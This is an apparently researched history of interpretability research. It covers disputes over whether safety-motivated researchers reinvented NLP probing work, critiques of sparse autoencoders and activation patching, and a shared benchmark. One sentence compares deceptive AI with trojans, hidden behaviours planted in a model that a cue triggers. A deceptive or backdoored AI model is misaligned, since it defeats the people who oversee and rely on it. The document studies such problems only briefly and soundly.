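Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made the most detailed case in a 2023 forum post, arguing that safety-motivated interpretability researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. Casper had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. Casper considered practical experience irreplaceable but thought this advice would leave blind spots. In a survey Casper co-wrote, safety-motivated researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four of the 21 subsections on methods for interpreting networks.

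NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov welcomed *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) as important work, but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint several other remarks from 2023 and 2024:

- Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".
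- Michael Saxon wrote that many people who study large language models don't engage with ACL papers. Saxon partly blamed policies that made it harder for early-career NLP researchers to post and publicise preprints.
- Yoav Artzi was reminded of an example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, and thought that an ability of current models was probably not new, even if they were better at it.
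- Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in a post involving autoencoders had appeared before, that the post didn't acknowledge much of the earlier work, and that this was "not atypical".
- Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic interpretability community rediscover certain geometric structures.

Only Belinkov identified a paper and its authors, so the other remarks are hard to check against a reference list. Some complaints also concern research outside NLP. One anonymous critic wanted Anthropic to pay more attention to compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing.

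Saphra and Wiegreffe add that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often cover language model research only from 2021 or 2022 onwards. Their examples are a podcast interview, a list of papers on GitHub and Neel Nanda's annotated list of favourite papers. A list of favourites doesn't have to be complete, but newcomers who relied on these guides would have missed most of the research on BERT and might not have known there was earlier work to cite.

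### Contrast-consistent search

One of Casper's examples was contrast-consistent search, a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and people can't always check its answers. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to find out what a model treats as true from its activations alone, without using any correct answers for training. The method works as follows:

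1. Write each question with both possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and save an activation vector for each.
3. Subtract the average "yes" vector from all the "yes" vectors, and do the same for "no". Otherwise, the easiest difference to find would be the answer word itself.
4. Train a linear classifier that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no".

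Exactly one version of each question should be true, so training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big)^2+\min(p_i^+,p_i^-)^2\Big]$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, and is needed because a classifier that always output 0.5 would make the first term zero. Hypothetical probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

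Training sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group means "yes". For their tests, the researchers used whichever assignment was more accurate. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a classifier trained on the same activations with the correct answers reached 83.7%.

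Contrast-consistent search is a form of probing because it trains a small classifier on a frozen model's activations. Burns and colleagues call the result a probe, and the 83.7% figure also comes from an ordinary supervised probe, which they use as an upper limit. Yet they cite no earlier probing research when they explain the method, and Casper found that their discussion of related work didn't engage with it either. Casper would have called the method "contrastive probing", and preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised" because the method needs pairs of opposite statements.

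Ignorance is an unlikely explanation here, because one of the four authors, Dan Klein, is a prominent NLP researcher at Berkeley. The method was also at least partly new. Most probes need correct labels, and Burns and colleagues replaced these with a rule of logic, which could be valuable when nobody knows the right answers. Casper mentioned a 2021 study by Hoyt and colleagues as an earlier example of unsupervised probing, but didn't claim that it used the same rule.

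Later researchers made the connection to probing explicit. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio for the linear probe. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also cites that paper, along with a study of concepts in BERT. Alain and Bengio had worked on image classifiers, so citing them credits the source of the method but doesn't direct readers to the NLP research on its problems.

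That research would have been useful, because NLP researchers already knew that a probe can succeed by using an unintended cue. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains that contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the answer word, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge. Researchers showed in 2023 that this second difference may be something else.

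### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Instead of explaining a model through neurons and circuits, they look for patterns of activity across many neurons at once. Their first step is to "read" a concept such as honesty or morality. They give the model texts that vary in how much of the concept they contain, ask it to consider the amount, and record its activations. They then look for a direction $v$ along which the activations differ most. A new activation $h$ gets the score

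$$v\cdot h$$

which indicates how strongly the concept is present. In the second step, "control", they change the model's behaviour, for example by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, their methods improved accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the models' ordinary answers.

Like Zou and colleagues' method, a linear probe scores an activation by its position along a direction. The main difference is that an ordinary probe learns the direction from labelled examples, whereas their method usually does without labels. NLP researchers had already combined reading activations with controlling the model, as Mario Giulianelli and colleagues did with verb agreement in 2018.

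Belinkov's complaint is difficult to judge from the current version of Zou and colleagues' paper, because they may have added some of the relevant citations after he complained in 2023. The March 2025 version cites Belinkov's review of probing, Alain and Bengio's probes, and the study of amnesic probing by Elazar and colleagues. It still omits Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, and it covers Alexander Turner's blog posts on steering but not the earlier paper on steering vectors by Nishant Subramani and colleagues.

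Zou and colleagues' claim to originality is a bigger problem than their missing references. They borrow a distinction from neuroscience between explaining thought through connected neurons and explaining it through patterns across populations of neurons, and write that the second view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". But most probing research had taken roughly that view for years. Hewitt and Manning, for example, had looked for syntax trees in the distances between whole activation vectors, not in single neurons. Zou and colleagues' related work section describes several studies that looked for concepts as directions, so they cited relevant work and still overstated the novelty of their approach.

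The new label has also kept the two literatures separate. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) lists probing among earlier techniques, then introduces representation engineering as a different approach.

### Superposition and entanglement

Casper spent the most time on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called them "polysemantic" in 2020, and also used the term "superposition". Machine learning researchers had already published a great deal on "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several of the factors that vary in the data. Casper traced this use of "entangled" to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

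According to Casper, Olah and colleagues mentioned the research on entanglement only once, without a citation. Casper believed they knew about it, which would make the omission another failure to cite. Casper accepted that most of the older studies concerned autoencoders, networks that compress and then rebuild their input, but saw no reason why this made the studies irrelevant.

How much the two ideas have in common depends on which of the new terms one compares with the old one. Suppose an image network has two neurons and has to represent an object's size $s$ and brightness $b$. The representation is entangled if the neurons compute

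$$n_1=\frac{s+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{s-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Both neurons respond to both properties, so either one is confusing on its own. But adding their values and dividing by $\sqrt2$ always gives the size, and subtracting instead of adding gives the brightness, so a rotation is enough to separate the two properties.

Superposition is harder to undo. In the pentagon described earlier, five features share two neurons, so no rotation can give each feature its own neuron.

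"Polysemantic" is therefore close to a new name for "entangled", while "superposition" describes one cause of entanglement. The nearest precedent for superposition is Arora and colleagues' study of word meanings, which already used the term. Casper also cited this study, and 1989 research on how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

Casper made a similar complaint about a 2022 attempt by Anthropic to reduce polysemanticity. The researchers trained a model with an activation function called the softmax linear unit:

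$$g(x)_i=x_i\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i$$

With inputs of 4, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others in its layer. Neuroscientists call this lateral inhibition. Casper pointed out that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, already used a form of it, and that Anthropic's researchers had said very little about earlier work of this kind. However, AlexNet's designers used it to improve accuracy, not to make neurons easier to interpret.

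### Six papers and their precedents

The table compares six influential works from 2021 to 2023 with the precedents described in this history.

| Work | Earlier research it acknowledges | Notable omission |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Studies of attention heads, the debate about attention as explanation, a survey of BERTology | Any detailed discussion of probing, for which it refers readers to the survey |
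| Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | Studies of attention heads by Voita, Clark and others | Michel and colleagues on removing heads one at a time |
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | Research on truthfulness and prompting | The probing literature, according to Casper |
| Redwood Research on causal scrubbing, 2022 | ROME and the indirect-object circuit | Both of the 2020 papers that swapped activations between runs |
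| Zou and colleagues, 2023 (March 2025 version) | Probing, amnesic probing, the debate about attention | Subramani and colleagues, control tasks |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Sparse coding of word embeddings and of BERT's activations | None of the main precedents for sparse coding |

Anthropic's three papers credit earlier work better than the complaints suggest. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were following the lead of several earlier papers on attention heads, and that most of their mathematical observations weren't new. They said they couldn't do justice to BERTology and recommended the survey by Rogers and colleagues. The guides that start in 2021 begin at about the time of this paper, which itself refers readers to older research.

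Olsson and colleagues list 51 references, five of them on attention patterns in transformers. They say it is widely accepted that previous-token heads form in many models, and credit Voita and Clark. They compare their own experiments on removing single heads to disabling genes in biology, but don't mention that Michel and colleagues had run much the same experiments on a translation model in 2019.

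Redwood most likely omitted the earlier work because its researchers didn't know about it. They had learned about swapping activations from ROME. A reader of Casper's post noticed that causal scrubbing was similar to causal abstraction and suspected duplicated effort.

These six works are not a representative sample, because most come from well-connected researchers whose readers would have noticed obvious omissions. Forum posts by newcomers often have no reference list, so the general standard of citation was probably lower. This is hard to check with bibliographic databases, which don't cover blogs and forums. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for publications on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, they found only 23 from 2024.

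### Replies to the complaints

Casper's readers disagreed about whether reinvention was a problem. One strongly objected to the post, arguing that reframing old ideas can be valuable, and Casper asked for the best case for that view. Superposition is a reasonable example. It gave researchers a specific explanation for polysemantic neurons, which led them to train much larger dictionaries than anyone had tried before. "Representation engineering" is a weaker example because the name mostly regroups methods that people were already using.

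Other readers thought some of Casper's parallels were too loose. Casper had compared mechanistic interpretability to program synthesis, in which computers write programs to meet a specification, because researchers who explain a network must also come up with a program that does what the network does. Program synthesis works poorly on large problems, so Casper expected the same of circuit research. One reader thought the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that calling this reinvention was much too strong. They added that simple problems have often led scientists to theories that work in the real world. Casper agreed, but saw no clear progress towards useful engineering after six years of work on circuits.

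Casper also compared deceptive AI with trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model to be triggered by a particular cue. A reader replied that deception is harder to define because it depends on how the model reasons and may not obviously change its behaviour.

Older work may also be less useful than it looks. One commenter on Lee Sharkey's 2025 essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* thought interpretability researchers had not used a 2013 method by David Sussillo and Omri Barak mainly because it works only on recurrent networks. Another participant in the discussion thought that knowing more computational neuroscience would have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount. The NLP literature is harder to dismiss, because much of it concerned transformers and some of it used the same techniques as mechanistic interpretability.

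Citation practices improved in places. Casper acknowledged that Anthropic's later work on superposition discussed entanglement much more thoroughly than the 2020 essay had. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash eventually led to a productive exchange of methods, though they give little evidence for this.

NLP researchers noticed the circuits work fairly quickly. Catherine Olsson gave an invited talk at BlackboxNLP nine months after the report on induction heads. The invitation shows that the workshop's organisers were interested, but not how often other NLP researchers cited the work.

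Researchers who were not worried about AI risk also neglected NLP research. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Many of the ICML papers were about images, which explains some of the difference, but it also suggests that people who entered language research from machine learning had seldom needed to read NLP papers.

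NLP researchers have also credited whoever popularised an idea. Many associate interpreting word vectors with word2vec, which appeared in 2013. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers in distributional semantics, the study of word meaning through patterns of use, had introduced these methods earlier, using vectors obtained by factorising matrices.

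## Do the old criticisms of probing and attention apply to the newer methods?

By 2021, NLP researchers had made three criticisms of their own methods that could also apply to mechanistic interpretability:

- A method may find apparent structure in a network that has had no training.
- An interpretation may hold only for the dataset that someone examined.
- A much simpler method may work just as well.

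All three criticisms turned out to apply to sparse autoencoders. Activation patching and circuit studies do better in one way, because they test what a model uses. But as with attention heat maps, very different explanations can fit the same behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Probing researchers had learned to compare trained networks with untrained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of features from a large learned dictionary. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of those models with random weights.

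A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to describe them and test the descriptions. Here, the researchers gave the language model texts that activated a feature and had it write a description. They then gave it texts with some tokens marked, and it had to judge from the description whether the feature activated on those tokens. They did this for 100 features from each autoencoder.

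For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding every time it occurred. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for one-layer transformers.

Random networks can score well because they still process the same token in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for a single token. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they mostly responded to only one or a few. So the autoencoders did find something that training had produced, but the usual score didn't show it.

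*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version, the dictionary's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The descriptions of its features scored 0.88, against 0.90 with full training. This version was also as good as a fully trained autoencoder at editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

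A limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning, though. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, a direction can gain a component of 0.6 along something new, which is large given that unrelated directions in a space this size have a similarity near zero. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

Their test on artificial data is more damaging. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance in these vectors. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

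### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show activity in its brain related to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar false positives, and propose a test for them. The researcher analyses the real network and gets a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised versions of the network and calculates

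$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}_{\text{random}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, since the lowest possible value is then 1/21.

They tried this on linear probes. When the probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. The probes had only 1,000 sentences, and later layers showed a trend in BERT's favour, so a larger test might find a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the word, which random layers also preserve.

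The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. To test whether Pythia represents geography, Méloux and colleagues kept its trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe could already predict places' coordinates fairly well from the embeddings, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. This fell to 0.38 after the random layers, and the probe did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, they could not have separated what the embeddings contain from what the later layers add.

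Causal methods can also fail such tests. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Denis Sutter and others in which causal abstraction produced explanations even for random networks. This is more likely when researchers have more freedom in how they match an algorithm to a network. Probing had a similar problem, since large probes could memorise random tags.

### One neuron, several themes

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences from each of several text sources that most activated a neuron in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these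 sources would have had a convincing but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

Two people looked for themes in such sets of ten sentences, using four sources of text. Both found a theme in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets picked at random. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different themes across the four sources.

The researchers attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to resemble one another, even if the direction has no particular meaning.

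Sparse autoencoders were supposed to provide better units than neurons, but some of their features are just as limited. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature in Gemma 2 that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a method scores a text with the property higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUROC dropped to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so "mentions of living rooms" described the feature accurately only on the English examples.

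Automatic descriptions can also be wrong from the start. Another feature detected texts about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". But some features do generalise. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to pictures although it was learned from text alone. Researchers have to test each feature on data unlike the examples they used to name it.

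### Are simpler methods better?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. It tested how well each method could detect a concept in text and how well it could steer the model to include the concept in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each of these answers from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

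| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
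| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means, which only subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering. Even counting words detected concepts about as well as the best autoencoder features. Linear probes were among the best at detection and the worst at steering, which again shows that information in a model's activations may not drive its output.

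The comparison was somewhat unfair to autoencoders. The descriptions of their features came from an automatic system that often missed abstract concepts, which Wu and colleagues say partly explains the poor results. But better labels might not have helped with steering, because choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features make better probes. They used 113 datasets and concentrated on difficult conditions, such as few training examples or many wrong labels. When they chose the best method for each dataset using validation data, adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods did not improve performance on average.

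Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder features. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Autoencoder probes beat standard probes on 2.2% of datasets with the last token and on 19.6% with the highest value. But when Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the standard probes a good way of combining tokens, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. The senior author of their study was Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, so this criticism came from inside the field.

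### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, replied that choosing features by their effect on the model's output closes most of the gap in steering. The texts that activate a feature are poor predictors of what amplifying it will do. This would explain why features that were good at detection did no better at steering in AxBench.

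*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) got close to LoRA's result on AxBench by using supervision to choose and label features. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself had scored well below a simple prompt. Using supervision also gives up part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which can find concepts without labelled examples.

Other researchers are still working on how to choose which features to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that simply picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour isn't the best strategy. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the directions of neighbouring features in the dictionary partly predict how hard a feature is to steer, so researchers could screen features before running the model. The prediction was weaker in deep layers.

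### Patching the wrong direction

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction in a model's activations that stores a variable, and tests it by patching only that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason.

A network with three neurons can show the problem. For an input $x$, let the neurons be $h_1=x$, $h_2=0$ and $h_3=x$, and let the output be $2h_2+h_3$. The output always equals $x$, and only $h_3$ is responsible, because $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is always zero.

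Now suppose a researcher patches the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run on the input 3 into a run on the input 1:

$$h\leftarrow h+v\,v^{\top}(h_{\text{source}}-h)$$

The patch uses information from a neuron that affects nothing to switch on a neuron that is never active in normal use. The neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes $2\cdot1+1=3$. The patch works perfectly, so $v$ misleadingly appears to store $x$. Patching either neuron alone leaves the output at 1.

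In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method, but they accepted that the examples had moved the field forward.

The exchange resembles the one about attention, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace constructed their alternative weights. The reply's objection that the original definition is too broad may be correct, but the three-neuron network still shows that a successful patch doesn't prove that a model normally uses the patched direction. Researchers can check for this by removing any part of the direction that can't affect the output and seeing whether the patch still works.

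### Would another researcher find the same circuit?

Networks often have more than one way to produce the same output. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which components $A$ and $B$ both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does one containing only $B$. The two circuits are the same size, so we can't decide which is right by preferring the smallest.

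More interventions can distinguish between these circuits. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components passes this test and the matching one for $B$. The backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit are a real example of this redundancy, and in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

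Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much automatically discovered circuits vary. They studied three tasks, including indirect objects and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two small Llama models. They drew 100 random samples from the same data, ran the circuit search on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 50 of them shared, would have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. They also reworded the prompts and changed the search settings.

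Almost all of these changes produced unstable circuits, partly because a connection's effect varies greatly between inputs, even among sentences of the same type. The fast approximations that researchers use on larger models also add noise, and small differences in the scores can then determine whether a connection is included. A published circuit may therefore be one of many that the same method could have found. The researchers recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the results agree.

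### An audit of causal claims

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state the assumptions their causal conclusions depend on, as economists often do. For example, researchers who conclude from patching that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour have to assume that the patch didn't activate a different pathway.

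Two people coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They found no section on such assumptions, but they could hardly have found one without seeing the main text. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it.

A separate audit of ten papers did examine the main text. None had a section dedicated to its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. This is better evidence, but one person did the coding and the papers weren't a random sample. The audit also has factual errors, such as placing Bricken and colleagues' features in GPT-2 when they studied a one-layer model. The three-neuron example shows why its recommendation is still sensible, since the patch gave exactly the expected output and only the unstated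 assumption was false.

### A track for checking old results

BlackboxNLP created a special track on reproducibility and reliability for its meeting in Budapest in late October 2026. The call for papers cites the results on random networks and the illusions found in BERT and GPT-2. It invited papers of up to six pages that repeat established findings with random baselines, report effect sizes, and test other datasets and models. The organisers, who included Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, said such work is usually hard to publish.

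They also ran a reproducibility challenge that explicitly welcomed negative results. Participants could strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which mattered, test the method in new settings, or evaluate it differently. The suggested reading included Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper on BERT and two LessWrong posts, one about how hard activation oracles are to use.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a separate study of the same problem from that month, concludes that a sparse autoencoder can function well even if its features are not reproducible.

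## Have the two communities merged?

The two communities have partly merged. Their researchers now write papers together, share software and call their field mechanistic interpretability. But most of the movement has been by NLP researchers, who have adopted the newer community's label and many of its methods, while few safety-motivated researchers have started attending NLP meetings regularly.

### People who work in both

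BlackboxNLP 2023 closed with a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where Neel Nanda acknowledged that the newer community was absent from NLP venues. Nanda was something of an exception, since that morning's programme included the Othello-GPT study by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg.

Little had changed a year later. In slides for a talk at the 2024 workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the mechanistic interpretability community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach".

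Mechanistic interpretability meetings were more mixed. Mor Geva and Nanda helped to organise ICML's 2024 workshop, where David Bau and Chris Olah both gave talks. Bau also helped to start the New England meetings with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Nanda and Atticus Geiger, who had developed interchange interventions, sat on the same panel at a NeurIPS workshop that December (NeurIPS, *Panel Discussion*, 2024). Geva, Geiger and Bau co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Nanda, several Anthropic researchers and Stephen Casper, who had accused the field of reinventing older work.

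Some researchers' careers have also spanned both communities. MATS had mainly brought in people from outside machine learning, but a similar programme, Anthropic Fellows, took Michael Hanna, an NLP researcher at the University of Amsterdam. Gabriele Sarti, who has helped to organise BlackboxNLP, moved from Groningen to Northeastern University, where Bau works.

### A common benchmark

Researchers who proposed a new method used to choose their own tasks and measures, which made it hard to tell whether the method was an improvement. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its 23 authors include Bau, Belinkov and Wiegreffe, and none listed an AI company as their affiliation.

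One of the benchmark's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. Each input, such as a sentence about Mary and John, comes with a partner that has a different right answer. The evaluators give every connection outside the proposed circuit its value from the partner input, then measure the gap $m$ between the model's scores for the two answers. If $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every connection patched, the circuit's faithfulness is

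$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the gap is 3 for the whole model, −3 with everything patched, and 2.4 for the circuit. Then $f$ is 5.4/6, or 0.9.

A circuit can also score above 1. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, some heads lower the score of the right name, so leaving them out widens the gap. Whether that makes the circuit better depends on the goal. A researcher who wants the parts that help the model would welcome it, but one who wants to explain what the model really does would not. Mueller and colleagues therefore used two measures. Both average over circuits of different sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections in the circuit:

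$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) should be close to zero. If $f$ were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD 0.2.

The method that did best overall has roots in both communities. Exact patching needs a separate run for each connection, which takes too long in large models. In 2023 Nanda described a shortcut called attribution patching. If a component's activation is $z$ on the original input and $z'$ on its partner, then the effect of swapping them is approximately

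$$(z'-z)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

so a few runs are enough to estimate every effect at once. The approximation is often poor, because the gradient can change between $z$ and $z'$. Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov improved it by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs, an idea they took from research on saliency.

On the indirect-object task, their method had a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.02 for Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion weights. Random circuits scored 0.75 and 0.72. Exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did worse on Qwen-2.5 because they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and because the effects of patching connections one at a time don't reliably predict the effect of patching many together.

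### Finding a variable

The benchmark's other track compares methods for locating a single variable in a model's activations. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by working out that the units produce a carry. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, they can replace its value with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, and the answer should change from 42 to 32. A method's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

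The table gives scores for a task about cities, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Swapping a city's continent should change the model's answer about the city's continent but not about its language. The scores are percentages averaged over the model's layers. The last two rows come from a competition held later in 2025.

| What the researchers swap | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
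| The whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected single dimensions of the vector | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| The same, with a simple nonlinear function | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| The same, with a small neural network | 83 | 70 | 72 |

Distributed alignment search, the Stanford method that learns which directions to swap, was the best of the original methods. It had an advantage because it used the hypothesised algorithm to construct its features, while the other methods used the algorithm only to select from existing features. But that advantage doesn't explain why sparse autoencoder features did no better than the vector's ordinary dimensions, since the researchers selected both in the same way.

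No method convincingly found the carry. The best average was 54% in Llama 3.1, and the results for Gemma 2 were at chance. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a form these methods can't find.

### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP (2025) used the benchmark for a competition of the kind NLP researchers call a shared task. To enter the final ranking, a method had to cover at least GPT-2 on indirect objects, and Qwen-2.5 on both indirect objects and multiple-choice questions. Four teams entered ten methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

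One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods, which improved CPR for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose effects changed sign when it resampled the data, and got some of the best CMD scores. A third team traced whole paths through the model instead of single connections. Its CMD score matched the best on GPT-2, at 0.02, but on Qwen-2.5 it was 0.57, not much better than a random circuit's. No method had the best score on both measures.

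The fourth team extended distributed alignment search with nonlinear functions (the last two rows of the table). Its scores for cities are much higher, but Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that aren't in the model, the same problem that affected large probes. They ask for further controls before anyone treats these variables as real. The simpler function did about as well as the neural network, so the extra flexibility doesn't seem to have improved the scores. Neither version has the control that Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes in 2019.

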